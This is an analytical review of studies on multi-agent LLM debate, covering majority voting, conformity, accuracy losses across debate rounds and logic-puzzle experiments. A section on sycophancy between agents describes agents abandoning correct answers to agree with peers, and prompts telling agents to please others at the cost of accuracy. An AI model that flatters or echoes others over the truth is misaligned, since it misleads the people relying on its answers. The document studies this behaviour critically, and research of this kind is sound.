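Choi and colleagues conclude from the theorem that the majority vote does essentially all the work. They support this with a version of Condorcet's result for independent agents that are each right with probability p, where p is above one half. The chance that a majority of N agents is right is at least

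1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

When five agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote has a 68.3% chance of being right, but the formula guarantees only 9.5%. The formula becomes informative for much larger groups. The evidence that voting works with five agents comes from the experiments and direct calculation. The martingale does not determine what happens to the vote afterwards.

### The same average accuracy with a different vote

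The martingale concerns the average agent, but a vote's accuracy also depends on whether the agents tend to be wrong at the same time. The following illustration does not come from Choi and colleagues.

In the same example, five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, and their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If all five adopt the answer of one randomly picked agent during the debate, their average accuracy stays at 60%. But the five votes now always agree, so the majority vote is also right only 60% of the time. This copying turns a right majority vote wrong on 19.0% of questions and a wrong one right on 10.8%.

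The effect reverses when each agent is right only 40% of the time. A majority vote is then right just 31.7% of the time, so having all five agents copy one chosen at random raises the majority's accuracy to 40%.

The agents might instead all copy the initial majority. The vote then stays the same, and the agents' average accuracy changes to match the vote's accuracy.

| Each agent at round 0 | What the agents copy | Average accuracy after | Vote before | Vote after |
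|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | one random agent | 60% | 68.3% | 60% |
| 60% | the initial majority | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| 40% | one random agent | 40% | 31.7% | 40% |
| 40% | the initial majority | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% |

The agents' average accuracy can therefore stay constant while the vote becomes less accurate, or rise while the vote's accuracy stays the same. In the example, the vote becomes less accurate because agents sometimes switch from the correct majority answer to the answer of a single mistaken agent.

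The counting model also lowers the vote's accuracy, but by less. Starting from counts of 3 and 2, one round of debate reduces the majority's accuracy from 68.3% to 66.7%, while each agent's expected accuracy stays at 60%. The majority's accuracy falls because a rise in belief helps the vote less than an equal fall hurts it. When five agents each have a belief of 0.7, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, 15 points more than at 0.6, but at 0.5 it is right half the time, 18 points less than at 0.6. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) states more generally that debate may change how agents' answers vary or correlate without making them more accurate on average.

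### The collapse on arithmetic

On arithmetic, Qwen's vote fell from 99 correct answers out of 100 to 76 after two rounds of debate and 67 after three. One Qwen agent working alone was right 81.4% of the time, so if all five had copied a random agent, the vote should have ended near 81. Because it fell well below that, the agents' average accuracy probably fell during the debate too.

Even the least favourable arrangement of answers would have done slightly better than 67. Five agents with an accuracy of 81.4% give about 93 wrong answers across the 100 problems. A vote can go wrong only when at least three of the five answers are wrong, which limits the number of wrong votes to 31, and the debate produced 33. The single-agent score has a margin of about four points, so this calculation is not decisive, but Choi and colleagues also report the average accuracy directly:

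| Average accuracy of Qwen agents | One agent alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 54.0% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 49.4% |
| GSM8K | 87.1% | 77.4% | 72.7% | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 42.5% | 40.5% |
| Medicine | 78.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 82.3% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 83.4% |

Choi and colleagues describe the scores from round 1 onward as essentially flat and present them as evidence for the martingale. This description fits medicine and CommonsenseQA. On arithmetic, however, the largest drop comes before that series begins, from 81.4% for a single agent to 54.0% at round 1. They label the independent answers round 0, which suggests that round 1 follows the first exchange. If so, the average agent's score fell 27 points after the first exchange, where the theory predicts no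 loss.

Round 1 could instead mean the independent answers, but then the 54.0% would conflict with the single-agent score and be hard to reconcile with a vote that is right 99% of the time. If five independent agents were each right 54% of the time, at least two would be right on only about 86% of problems, and a correct answer with a single vote rarely wins. If each were right 81.4% of the time, at least two would be right on 99.5% of problems. The vote could then be right 99% of the time if the wrong answers differed from one another, as they easily can when the answer is a number.

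The martingale therefore does not explain the collapse on arithmetic. An initial majority overpowering a correct minority does not explain it either, because the correct answer won the round 0 vote on 99 of the 100 problems. Agents that always adopted the most common answer would have kept the score at 99.

After five rounds, the average agent was right 49.4% of the time, while the vote was right 67.0% of the time. These figures would have been equal if the agents had all agreed, so the agents still disagreed on some questions and had not formed an echo chamber.

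Some of the lost accuracy may come from having to read and combine other responses. After two rounds, the vote was right on 84% of the arithmetic problems when each agent read only some of its peers' responses, 76% when it read all of them, and 43% when a central agent combined the responses and wrote the update. Choi and colleagues also limited each response to 512 tokens (short pieces of text), so an agent that used most of its response to check other calculations may have reached the limit before giving an answer. They do not report how often this happened. The single-agent baseline answers only once, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy Qwen would have lost by revising its answer without peers.

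### When debate does better than the martingale

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the martingale as a null hypothesis, the result expected if agents merely mix one another's answers. Qwen2.5-3B matched it and gained little over the initial vote. Under the same procedure, the newer Qwen3-4B kept a gain over the vote across several rounds. The martingale may therefore describe some weaker models without describing debate in general.

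Their formula for the gain shows why a good initial vote is hard to improve:

change in the vote's accuracy = H × R + M × I − V × L

H is the share of questions on which the initial vote is wrong but at least one agent is right, and R is the fraction of those that the debate corrects. M is the share on which no agent starts with the correct answer, and I is the fraction of those that the debate corrects. V is the share on which the initial vote is right, and L is the fraction of those on which the vote is wrong after the debate.

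Qwen's initial vote was right on 99% of the arithmetic questions, so H and M together came to 1%, and debate could raise accuracy by at most one point but could lower it by up to 99. On GSM8K, the initial vote was right on 94% of the questions. A debate that corrected half of the remaining 6% would still lower overall accuracy if it changed more than 3.2% of the right votes to wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues also compared debate with a larger vote that used a similar amount of computation. With Qwen3-4B, four debating agents averaged 74.8% across eight sets of questions after three rounds, while a vote over 20 independent answers averaged 71.6%. Most of that lead came from 60 questions on morality, on which debate scored 50% and the vote scored 30%. Without those questions, debate led by 0.8 points.

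A separate control gives clearer evidence that the exchange itself contributed. Zhao and colleagues used a model as a judge to help choose the final answer. A judge can improve the score even without a debate, so they applied the same final step to the answers from every round. Across four teams and five benchmarks, judging the round 0 answers raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%, while judging the answers from the third round of debate gave 78.5%. The exchange therefore accounted for about two points of the improvement. But on a set of mathematics problems, all four teams built on another model, OLMo3-7B, finished with lower accuracy than their initial vote, even though on 3 to 6% of the questions that vote was wrong and a minority of agents had the correct answer.

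Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to reasoning as well as to the number of answers. They took correct and incorrect arguments from the debates, removed every mention of the answer, and matched the arguments in length. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, agents favoured the right answer more after a correct argument than after an incorrect one. This contradicts the hypothesis that only the number of answers matters. It doesn't show whether correct arguments are more persuasive than incorrect ones, because an agent equally persuaded by both would also move toward the right answer after a correct argument and away from it after an incorrect one.

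Later designs are meant to move agents toward the correct answer during debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives confident answers more weight, and *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise what they read.

### Locking in the correct answer or the majority

If debate is neutral because agents abandon right and wrong answers alike, preventing them from abandoning right answers should improve it. Choi and colleagues tested this with an oracle, a procedure that consults the answer key. Once an agent gives the correct answer, the oracle keeps it for the rest of the debate, while mistaken agents continue to revise theirs. After five rounds, the Qwen team averaged 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for the initial vote and about 71% for plain debate.

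This method works only on questions whose answers are already known. The result is also limited evidence about the effect of argument, because the oracle gives each mistaken agent several more attempts and keeps any correct answer. An agent with an independent 60% chance of being right on each attempt would be right at least once in three attempts 93.6% of the time, without reading anything from its peers.

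The oracle still scored below the initial vote on arithmetic, 94% to 99%. Even when correct agents are protected, they can lose the vote if only two agents start with the right answer. The other three may start with different wrong answers and then settle on the same one, which outvotes the two. Random variation between runs could also account for some of the difference.

The other two variants work without an answer key:

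- In **MAD-Conformist**, an agent whose answer matched the majority in the previous round keeps that answer. The other agents revise as usual.
- In **MAD-Follower**, each agent has a 30% chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer. Otherwise, it revises as usual.

Conformist and Follower both make agents defer more to the majority, but they still beat plain debate on average. After five rounds with Qwen, Conformist averaged 75.2% and Follower 75.8%. Most of the improvement came from arithmetic and GSM8K. Conformist raised the arithmetic score from 67% to 89% and the GSM8K score from 83.3% to 91.3%, while the other five benchmarks changed little overall.

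The copying example shows how this can happen. When agents are right more often than not and their mistakes are fairly independent, the majority is more reliable than the average agent. Plain debate sometimes moves agents away from a correct majority, and Conformist prevents that. If three of the five agents agree at the start and the rule applies from the first exchange, those three never change their answer, so the result of the vote cannot change. Debate can then change the result only on questions where no answer starts with three supporters.

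Conformist reduces the number of correct votes that debate turns wrong, but the same rule also protects a wrong majority, so the team loses the chance to correct an error backed by three agents. Both variants still averaged less than the initial vote's 76.9%, so the simplest way for these Qwen teams to keep the majority's accuracy was to vote at round 0 without debating.

### Voting or waiting for agreement

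A debate can also end by consensus, with the agents talking until enough of them agree. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven decision rules, including majority voting and unanimity, while keeping the rest of the debate the same. Voting rules improved performance by 13.2% on reasoning tasks compared with the other rules, while consensus rules improved it by 2.8% on knowledge tasks.

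This comparison concerns how a discussion ends, so it does not directly measure whether the discussion helped. But Kaesberg and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and agents, and found that more discussion before a vote reduced performance, while more agents improved it. Both results match the averages from Choi and colleagues, whose teams did worse after five rounds than after two and generally did better with more agents.

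The advantage of voting on reasoning tasks also resembles the results on arithmetic and GSM8K. This may be because wrong answers vary more on calculations than on knowledge questions, where agents may share a false belief.

The choice of rule also affects a correct minority. Under majority voting, an agent can keep its answer and lose the vote, which leaves a record of the disagreement. Under a unanimity rule, the debate cannot reach a decision until that agent changes its answer or persuades all the others. Methods that delay agreement may therefore be useful. Kaesberg and colleagues tested two methods designed to make the agents' answers more diverse. All-Agents Drafting improved performance by up to 3.3% and Collective Improvement by up to 7.4%.

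## Strong and weak models in one debate

Most of the teams Choi and colleagues tested contained copies of a single model. Wynn and colleagues put models of very different ability into the same debate to see whether a strong agent corrects the weak ones or adopts their answers. They used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all from 2023 or 2024 and far weaker than current models.

Working alone, GPT-4o-mini answered 82.6% of MMLU questions correctly, Llama 55.6% and Mistral 34.0%. Guessing would score about 25%. Wynn and colleagues formed all ten possible teams of three from these models and ran two rounds of debate after round 0. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, with five random seeds. The table shows the vote's accuracy, in percent, before and after debate.

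| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
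| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Debate lowered the vote's accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons. On average, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU and rose by 0.3 points on GSM8K.

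Many of the individual differences are uncertain. The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0% for one Llama and two Mistrals, is about five times its standard error if the two scores are independent. The largest gain, from 57.8% to 63.4% for the team with one of each model, is only one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. By the same calculation, seven of the 30 differences exceed twice their standard error. Five of those are falls, all in teams with at least one Mistral, and the other two are gains on GSM8K in teams with one GPT. (Both votes cover the same questions, so the calculation probably overstates the uncertainty.)

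No single drop on CommonsenseQA passes that test, but all ten teams lost accuracy there. The teams share models, so their results are not independent. Even so, chance would rarely produce that pattern.

Wynn and colleagues stress that debate can do harm even when strong models outnumber weak ones. Their evidence comes mainly from groups of two Llamas and one Mistral, which lost 7 to 8 points on every benchmark, about twice as much as groups of three Llamas. Groups of two GPTs and one Mistral lost at most 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

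### Votes won by a single agent

The fall from 40.0% to 28.0% must come from questions on which the right answer had been winning the vote. A strong agent switching to the answer shared by two weak ones cannot explain it, because an agent that joins a majority does not change the result of the vote.

In some of those wins, probably only one agent had the correct answer. On GSM8K, a single Mistral was right 34.2% of the time, so in a team with one GPT and two Mistrals, at least one Mistral could be right on at most 68.4% of the problems. The round 0 vote was right on 90.2%, so on at least a fifth of the problems, GPT must have been the only agent with the correct answer. It won those votes because the Mistrals gave two different wrong answers or none that the program could read.

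The treatment of ties therefore affects how useful debate appears. Debate tends to turn a three-way split into a majority, which can only hurt if ties had been going to the strongest model's answer, but can help if they had been going to a weaker model's. This may be why the team with one of each model gained on MMLU. Its round 0 vote scored 57.8%, eight points below that of the team with one GPT and two Mistrals, although it had a Llama, a stronger model, in place of one Mistral. Even after its gain, it was 19 points behind GPT-4o-mini working alone.

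### Correct agents with no support

Across all the debates, agents changed more answers from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct, so their average accuracy fell. Harmful changes were more common in the second exchange than in the first. Accuracy could have fallen even if wrong arguments were no more persuasive than right ones, because agents that are usually right start with more correct answers than wrong ones.

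Wynn and colleagues then counted how many of a correct agent's two peers shared its answer before it switched to a wrong one. The more peers agreed with the agent, the less likely it was to switch. The size of the effect varied by model and benchmark. On GSM8K, Llama gave up correct answers far more often than either GPT-4o-mini or Mistral, so ability alone did not explain a model's susceptibility.

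They regard this as preliminary evidence of social influence, but the difficulty of the questions could produce the same pattern without any influence. Suppose every agent is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 30% of the time on the hard half. Three agents answer each question, then answer it again without reading any of the earlier answers.

| Peers that agreed with a correct agent | Chance that its second answer is wrong |
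|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 12% |

An agent gives up a correct answer more than five times as often when no other agent shares it as when two others do. This is because a correct answer that nobody else shares is nearly always to a hard question, which the agent first got right partly by luck.

Real debates probably combine this effect with actual influence. Some of that influence need not be social, since an agent may simply be weighing its peers' answers as evidence, as in Estornell and Liu's lemma. An unsupported agent in a team of three also doesn't always face a majority, since its two peers may disagree with each other. Separating these causes requires a control with no peers and a test that varies the peers' responses while holding the question and the agent's answer fixed.

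### A payoff for correct answers

Language models often agree with a user's stated belief even when it is wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. Wynn and colleagues asked whether agents are also sycophantic toward one another, and tried to counter this with an idea from political science. Paying people for correct answers to factual questions reduces the partisan slant in their answers.

The revised prompt gave each agent a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and told it to maximise its total payoff. Each round's request to update its answer repeated this goal. Harmful switches did not become significantly less common, regardless of how many peers agreed with the agent, and in many cases they became more common.

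This is weak evidence against sycophancy as a cause. The payoff existed only as text in the prompt, and failing to earn it had no consequences for the model. Paying survey respondents for correct answers works when they know the right answer but prefer to give another, but it can't help those who have come to believe the wrong one. An agent that expects the majority to be right would also maximise its payoff by following the majority. The revised prompt also no longer described the other responses as "additional advice", and Du and colleagues had found that this kind of wording affects how quickly agents converge.

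### Measuring agreement between agents

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tried to directly measure sycophancy between agents, which they defined as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the task. Their teams of two or three agents used Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B, both larger than the open models in Wynn and colleagues' study. The teams debated for five rounds on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the roughly 1,200 in CommonsenseQA's validation set.

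Their main measure is the disagreement collapse rate. This is the percentage of questions on which not every agent is right at the end, counting only those on which the agents disagree in round 0 and at least one is right.

| Team | MMLU-Pro: best single model → debate | Collapse rate | CommonsenseQA: best single model → debate | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.5 → 66.6 | 62.7 | 85.5 → 83.6 | 81.7 |
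| 2 Llama | 62.9 → 62.0 | 62.1 | 85.0 → 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 → 65.8 | 55.3 | 85.5 → 81.0 | 80.4 |
| 3 Qwen | 66.5 → 72.1 | 31.7 | 85.5 → 85.6 | 43.4 |
| 2 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 → 73.0 | 27.5 | 85.5 → 85.9 | 43.3 |
| 1 Qwen, 2 Llama | 66.5 → 70.4 | 33.3 | 85.5 → 84.9 | 51.6 |
| 3 Llama | 62.9 → 65.2 | 36.6 | 85.0 → 84.5 | 49.4 |

The rate counts debates that end in disagreement as well as those that end in a shared mistake, so "collapse" overstates what happened in some of them. The rates for pairs are still high. If one of two agents is right and they settle on either answer at random, the rate would be 50%, but on CommonsenseQA it was above 80%.

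Adding a third agent cut the rate sharply, and Yao and colleagues suggest that larger groups resist sycophancy better. But the lower rate may reflect conformity that happened to help. A group of three can begin with two agents right and one wrong, and everyone then ends up right if the mistaken agent follows the majority. This can't happen in a pair, because two agents who disagree have no majority to follow.

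Yao and colleagues say in their abstract that sycophancy makes debate less accurate than a single agent. Their results support this for most of the pairs, but every team of three beat the best single model on MMLU-Pro, by 2.3 to 6.5 points. They compared the teams with one model, not with a round 0 vote, so voting could account for those gains.

GPT-5-mini rated each agent's sycophancy from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for pure echoing. On CommonsenseQA, agents with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.902. Part of that correlation is built into the measure, because the rating instructions ask whether an agent changed its response to match others without independent reasoning. An agent that abandons a correct answer is therefore likely to get a high rating for that same switch. The debate prompt also limited explanations to 100 words, which left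 agents little room to show independent reasoning.

The ratings were lowest in the first round of debate and rose afterwards. Yao and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three rounds. However, the later ratings may come from a different set of questions, because the easier disagreements have been settled by then.

Yao and colleagues' second experiment provides better evidence about causes because it varied how agreeable the agents were. They used eight versions of the prompt, ranging from a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy first to a "peacemaker" that tries to please the other agents even if that makes it less accurate. They tested every combination of these prompts in pairs of agents.

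On CommonsenseQA, the accuracy of two Qwen agents ranged only from 82.0% to 83.9% across 45 combinations of instructions, compared with 83.6% without them. Accuracy fell most, by 1.6 points, when both agents were peacemakers, told to please each other. The best combination raised it by about a quarter of a point, or three questions. Agents already agree on most questions in this benchmark, which limits how much any instruction can change the score.

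Accuracy varied more with the assigned roles when the paired models were different. A Qwen and Llama pair scored between 79.0% and 82.1% on the same questions, and on MMLU-Pro the best and worst combinations of roles were 5.9 points apart. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing troublemakers with peacemakers, although this pair did best on CommonsenseQA when both models were troublemakers. Like the payoff prompt, asking agents to value accuracy did little to improve it.

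### Do different models debate better?

Wynn and colleagues present their results as evidence against Estornell and Liu's theoretical claim that diversity should improve debate. The theorem on similar models predicts that copies of one model will settle on a shared answer, but it does not imply that replacing a copy with a different model always raises accuracy. A Mistral model that is usually wrong adds errors along with diversity.

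Their design makes the two hard to separate, because swapping a GPT for a Mistral changes both the team's diversity and its average ability. One comparison in their data keeps average ability the same. The team with one of each model can be set against the average of the three homogeneous teams:

| Change after debate, in points | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each model | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
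| Average of the three homogeneous teams | −3.4 | −4.1 | −0.1 |

The mixed team did better on all three benchmarks in this comparison, but the margins of error are wide, and the way ties were handled may have helped it on MMLU. Diversity may therefore help a debate even though adding a weak model lowers the final score.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison of debate methods, found a similar pattern. One test ran debates among three agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. With standard debate, mixed teams averaged 72.9% on three text benchmarks, the same as the best homogeneous team, while the worst homogeneous team averaged 63.6%. On three benchmarks that include images, mixed teams averaged 61.9%, the best homogeneous team 62.6% and the worst 29.3%. Mixed teams rarely beat the best homogeneous team but came close, which is useful to a developer who doesn't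 know in advance which model is best.

Li and colleagues' results also raise a question about the size of the losses Wynn and colleagues found. In Li and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.8% on MMLU alone, 73.4% with a vote over five independent answers, and 74.6% after a debate among three copies. In Wynn and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 55.6% alone and fell from 61.6% to 57.8% in debate. The two studies report similar scores for GPT-4o-mini, 82.2% and 82.6%, so different samples of questions are unlikely to explain the 16-point gap between Llama's scores alone.

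Differences in prompts or in how a program reads the answers could explain it. Li and colleagues used a separate model to identify each final answer. If Wynn and colleagues' program missed more of Llama's answers after debate than before, part of the apparent harm would be a scoring error like the one Choi and colleagues found on GSM8K.

### One hundred failed debates

Li and colleagues also read 100 debates that ended in a wrong answer and sorted them by hand into four categories:

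- **Collective delusion**, in which agents reinforce one another's mistaken assumptions, accounted for 65%.
- **Selection failure**, in which a correct answer appears but the final step does not choose it, accounted for 17%.
- **Incorrect conformity**, in which a correct agent adopts a wrong consensus, accounted for no more than 10%.
- **Context degradation**, in which repetition or formatting problems spoil the debate, also accounted for no more than 10%.

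In one of their examples, the agents had to judge whether either of two statements described something morally wrong: "I didn't peek at my teenage sister showering" and "I said my stomach hurt because I felt sharp pains." Neither does, but one agent thought the second statement was a lie. After reading the other opinions, an agent that had answered correctly called the second statement debatable and switched to the wrong answer. It had learned no new facts, since the statement already gives the sharp pains as the reason for the complaint.

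Conformity accounts for a small share of the failures, but correct minorities may still yield often. In many failed debates, probably no agent had a right answer to give up. If 12 of the 100 failed debates had started with a correct minority and eight of those minorities had yielded, conformity would account for 8% of the failures but two thirds of the cases in which it was possible. The sample also excludes debates that ended correctly, including any in which a correct minority persuaded the others.

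When one agent starts out right and the others reinforce one another until it joins them, whether to call the failure conformity or collective delusion is also a matter of judgement. Selection failure is easier to recognise, and it was more common than conformity. Under a majority vote, it includes cases where a correct agent resists its peers to the end and is outvoted, so persuading agents to keep their answers would not have corrected the result in those cases.

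## Logic puzzles in which the majority is known to be right or wrong

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles, which avoid two problems with general benchmarks. On those benchmarks, a single mark for the whole answer doesn't show the step at which an agent went wrong, and a faulty answer key can make a correct majority look mistaken. They recorded each agent's answer at every stage of the debate, and whether the agent began that stage in the majority or the minority.

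### Knights, knaves and spies

Each player in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents must work out every player's role from the players' statements and a hint that is always true. The prompt includes this example:

- Violet says that the number of spies is odd.
- Uma says that Violet is lying.
- Xavier says that exactly one of Violet and himself is a knave.
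- The hint is that there is exactly one spy.

The solution takes four steps:

1. One is an odd number, so Violet told the truth and is not a knave.
2. Uma's statement is therefore false, so she is not a knight.
3. If Xavier's statement were true, he would have to be the knave, since Violet is not. But a knave cannot tell the truth, so his statement is false. That means he is neither a knave nor a knight, and must be the spy.
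4. There is only one spy, so Violet is the knight and Uma is the knave.

A program can test every possible combination of roles against the statements and the hint. There are 27 combinations with three players and 19,683 with nine, which is still easy to check. Wu and colleagues built 1,800 puzzles with four to nine players. Each has a definite solution, so a majority that gives a player a different role from the one in the solution is certainly wrong.

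### One player at a time

In round 0, each agent assigns a role to every player. The agents then discuss one player per round. They read one another's positions and reasons, say which agents they agree with, choose a role for that player, and write a new solution for the whole puzzle. A final majority vote settles each player's role, and a stronger model such as GPT-5 breaks ties.

Two features of the prompts may make a majority harder to resist. From the second player onward, the prompt lists the majority's choice for each earlier player as the "consensus". The prompts also include an instruction not to consider the other players' roles while discussing a player, although the puzzles depend on those roles. In the example, working out Xavier's role requires knowing that Violet is not a knave.

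Wu and colleagues sorted small commercial models from 2025 by accuracy and by how confident they said they were, then formed six teams:

| Team | Models |
|---|---|
| Mix A, balanced (the standard team) | GPT-5-nano, Qwen-Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Mix B, with an overconfident weak agent | GPT-5-mini, Qwen-Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Mix C, diverse | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini |
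| Mix D, strong | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini |
| Strong homogeneous | three copies of GPT-5-nano |
| Weak homogeneous | three copies of GPT-4.1-mini |

They changed one feature of the standard team at a time. They added a fourth agent, showed the agents one another's confidence scores, let them choose the order of discussion, or went through all the players twice.

Mix D was the most accurate of the mixed teams, followed by Mix A. Changing the order, depth or confidence display barely helped the team of three GPT-4.1-mini copies. Across 745 debates, the best predictor of the final share of correct roles was the initial share. Other things being equal, a team that started 10 percentage points higher finished about 6 points higher. The estimated effects of visible confidence, order and a second pass were between 1.9 and 3.5 points, and none differed reliably from zero. But the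 standard errors were 1.5 to 1.9 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Adding a fourth agent raised accuracy by 6.6 points, but Wu and colleagues always added the strongest one, so the gain may be due more to that agent's ability than to the larger team.

Teams also finished 8.5 points higher when they began without a clear majority. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that some early disagreement is productive, but part of the gap has a simpler explanation. There are only three possible roles, so if three agents each choose a different role for a player, one of them must be right. When two or three agents agree on a wrong role, there may be no agent with the right one.

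### Large gains, and correct agents that still lost

Debate raised accuracy much more on these puzzles than on most general benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved completely.

| Players | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 77.1 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 46.7 | 27.1 | 55.6 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 36.0 | 22.7 | 44.9 |

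The tie-breaking model cannot explain the whole improvement, because the agents' own solutions also became more accurate. Much of the improvement may come from weak agents adopting a strong agent's solution. The initial average of 35% is consistent with one agent solving nearly every puzzle and the other two solving hardly any.

The vote did worse than the average agent at every puzzle size, before and after debate. This can happen when the right solution tends to belong to one agent that the other two outvote. On the four-player puzzles, the average agent finished 7.8 points above the vote. Assuming teams of three and the same scoring for agents and votes, at most one agent can have the complete solution when the vote is wrong, and that agent adds only a third of a puzzle to the average. At least 23% of these puzzles must therefore have ended with one correct agent outvoted, which is about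 three quarters of the failures at that size. The same calculation gives at least half of the failures with six players and two fifths with eight.

### The four starting positions

At the start of each player's round, Wu and colleagues recorded whether each agent was in the majority or the minority and whether it had assigned that player the right role. At the end of the round, they checked whether the role it assigned was right.

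| Starting position | How often the agent ended the round correct |
|---|---|
| Correct, in the majority | over 97% for every model |
| Wrong, in the majority | 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5-mini, 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in Mix A |
| Correct, in the minority | more often than agents that were wrong and in the minority |
| Wrong, in the minority | less often than agents that were correct and in the minority |

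The 3.6% is the share of rounds in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite corrected its answer after starting out wrong as part of a wrong majority. It stayed wrong in the other 96.4%. Because it had no correct answer to abandon in any of these rounds, the figure is not a rate of harmful conformity. Later papers nevertheless quote it as evidence that agents abandon correct answers. *Minority Sentinel* (2026), for example, cites it as a sign that agents "tend to abandon their correct judgments and conform to the majority".

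It also comes from one model in one team. The same model's correction rate differed markedly in Mix B, where it had different teammates. The Mix A rate cannot be compared directly with the stronger models' rates, because those models debated with other partners.

Majority pressure may explain why so few agents left a wrong majority, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite may also have been unable to solve the puzzle, with or without peers. In some rounds, all three agents may have made the same mistake, leaving no correct argument to learn from. The experiment can't separate these causes because it had no control in which agents worked without peers.

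Wu and colleagues also estimated how each kind of change affected the final score. Players rarely moved from a wrong majority to the right answer, but these moves had the largest positive effect, and the effect grew with the number of players. The size of the effect is partly arithmetic, because in a team of three one such move can turn a wrong vote right.

### Attachment to the first answer

Wu and colleagues took the difference between the two minority positions as a sign that agents favour their initial stance. Attachment to an initial answer would be enough to produce that difference. For example, an agent in the minority that ignores the arguments and keeps its answer 70% of the time, whether or not it is right, would keep 70% of its correct answers and correct at most 30% of its wrong ones.

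The protocol encourages attachment too. Each agent has its own chat history, and the prompt marks its earlier position with the word "YOU".

Still, the difference could arise without any attachment. An agent that rechecks a valid deduction will find that it holds, while an agent with a wrong answer has to find its error and then build a new solution. The comparison is also uneven because a wrong agent in the minority may face a majority that is wrong too. If the player is a knight, for example, two agents may answer "knave" and the third "spy", and the third agent would still be wrong if it followed the majority.

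Ordinary debates between copies of Qwen3-8B show the opposite pattern on three of four benchmarks. These results come from Wu, Song and colleagues, a separate group, who measured harmful conformity and beneficial correction directly:

| Benchmark | Correct minority answers that did not change to the wrong majority answer | Wrong minority answers that changed to the correct majority answer |
|---|---|---|
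| GSM8K | 56.7% | 65.2% |
| MATH-500 | 48.6% | 73.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.3% | 79.3% |

On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, agents in the minority gave up about half of their correct answers and nearly three quarters of their wrong ones. Agents that mainly kept their first answers would not change them this often. On every benchmark, the minority agents abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones, so they did more than follow the majority, although wrong answers may simply be less stable.

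Models probably differ in how attached they are to their own answers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models by telling each one that its peers unanimously disagreed with it. More accurate models kept more of their correct answers on MMLU when the peers were wrong (a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy). They also accepted fewer corrections when the peers were right (−0.42). The second result could also arise because the questions that an accurate model gets wrong tend to be hard.

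### Another model as judge of the arguments

To find out whether agents followed good reasons, Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 score each agent's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing from 1 (chaotic) to 4 (solid). They did this for Mix B and Mix C on puzzles with six and eight players. They counted an agent as rational if it followed an opinion rated 3 or 4, whether its own or a peer's.

Rational agents ended with the correct role more than 90% of the time. The others mostly did so less than 55% of the time, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents correct their errors because they attend to valid arguments.

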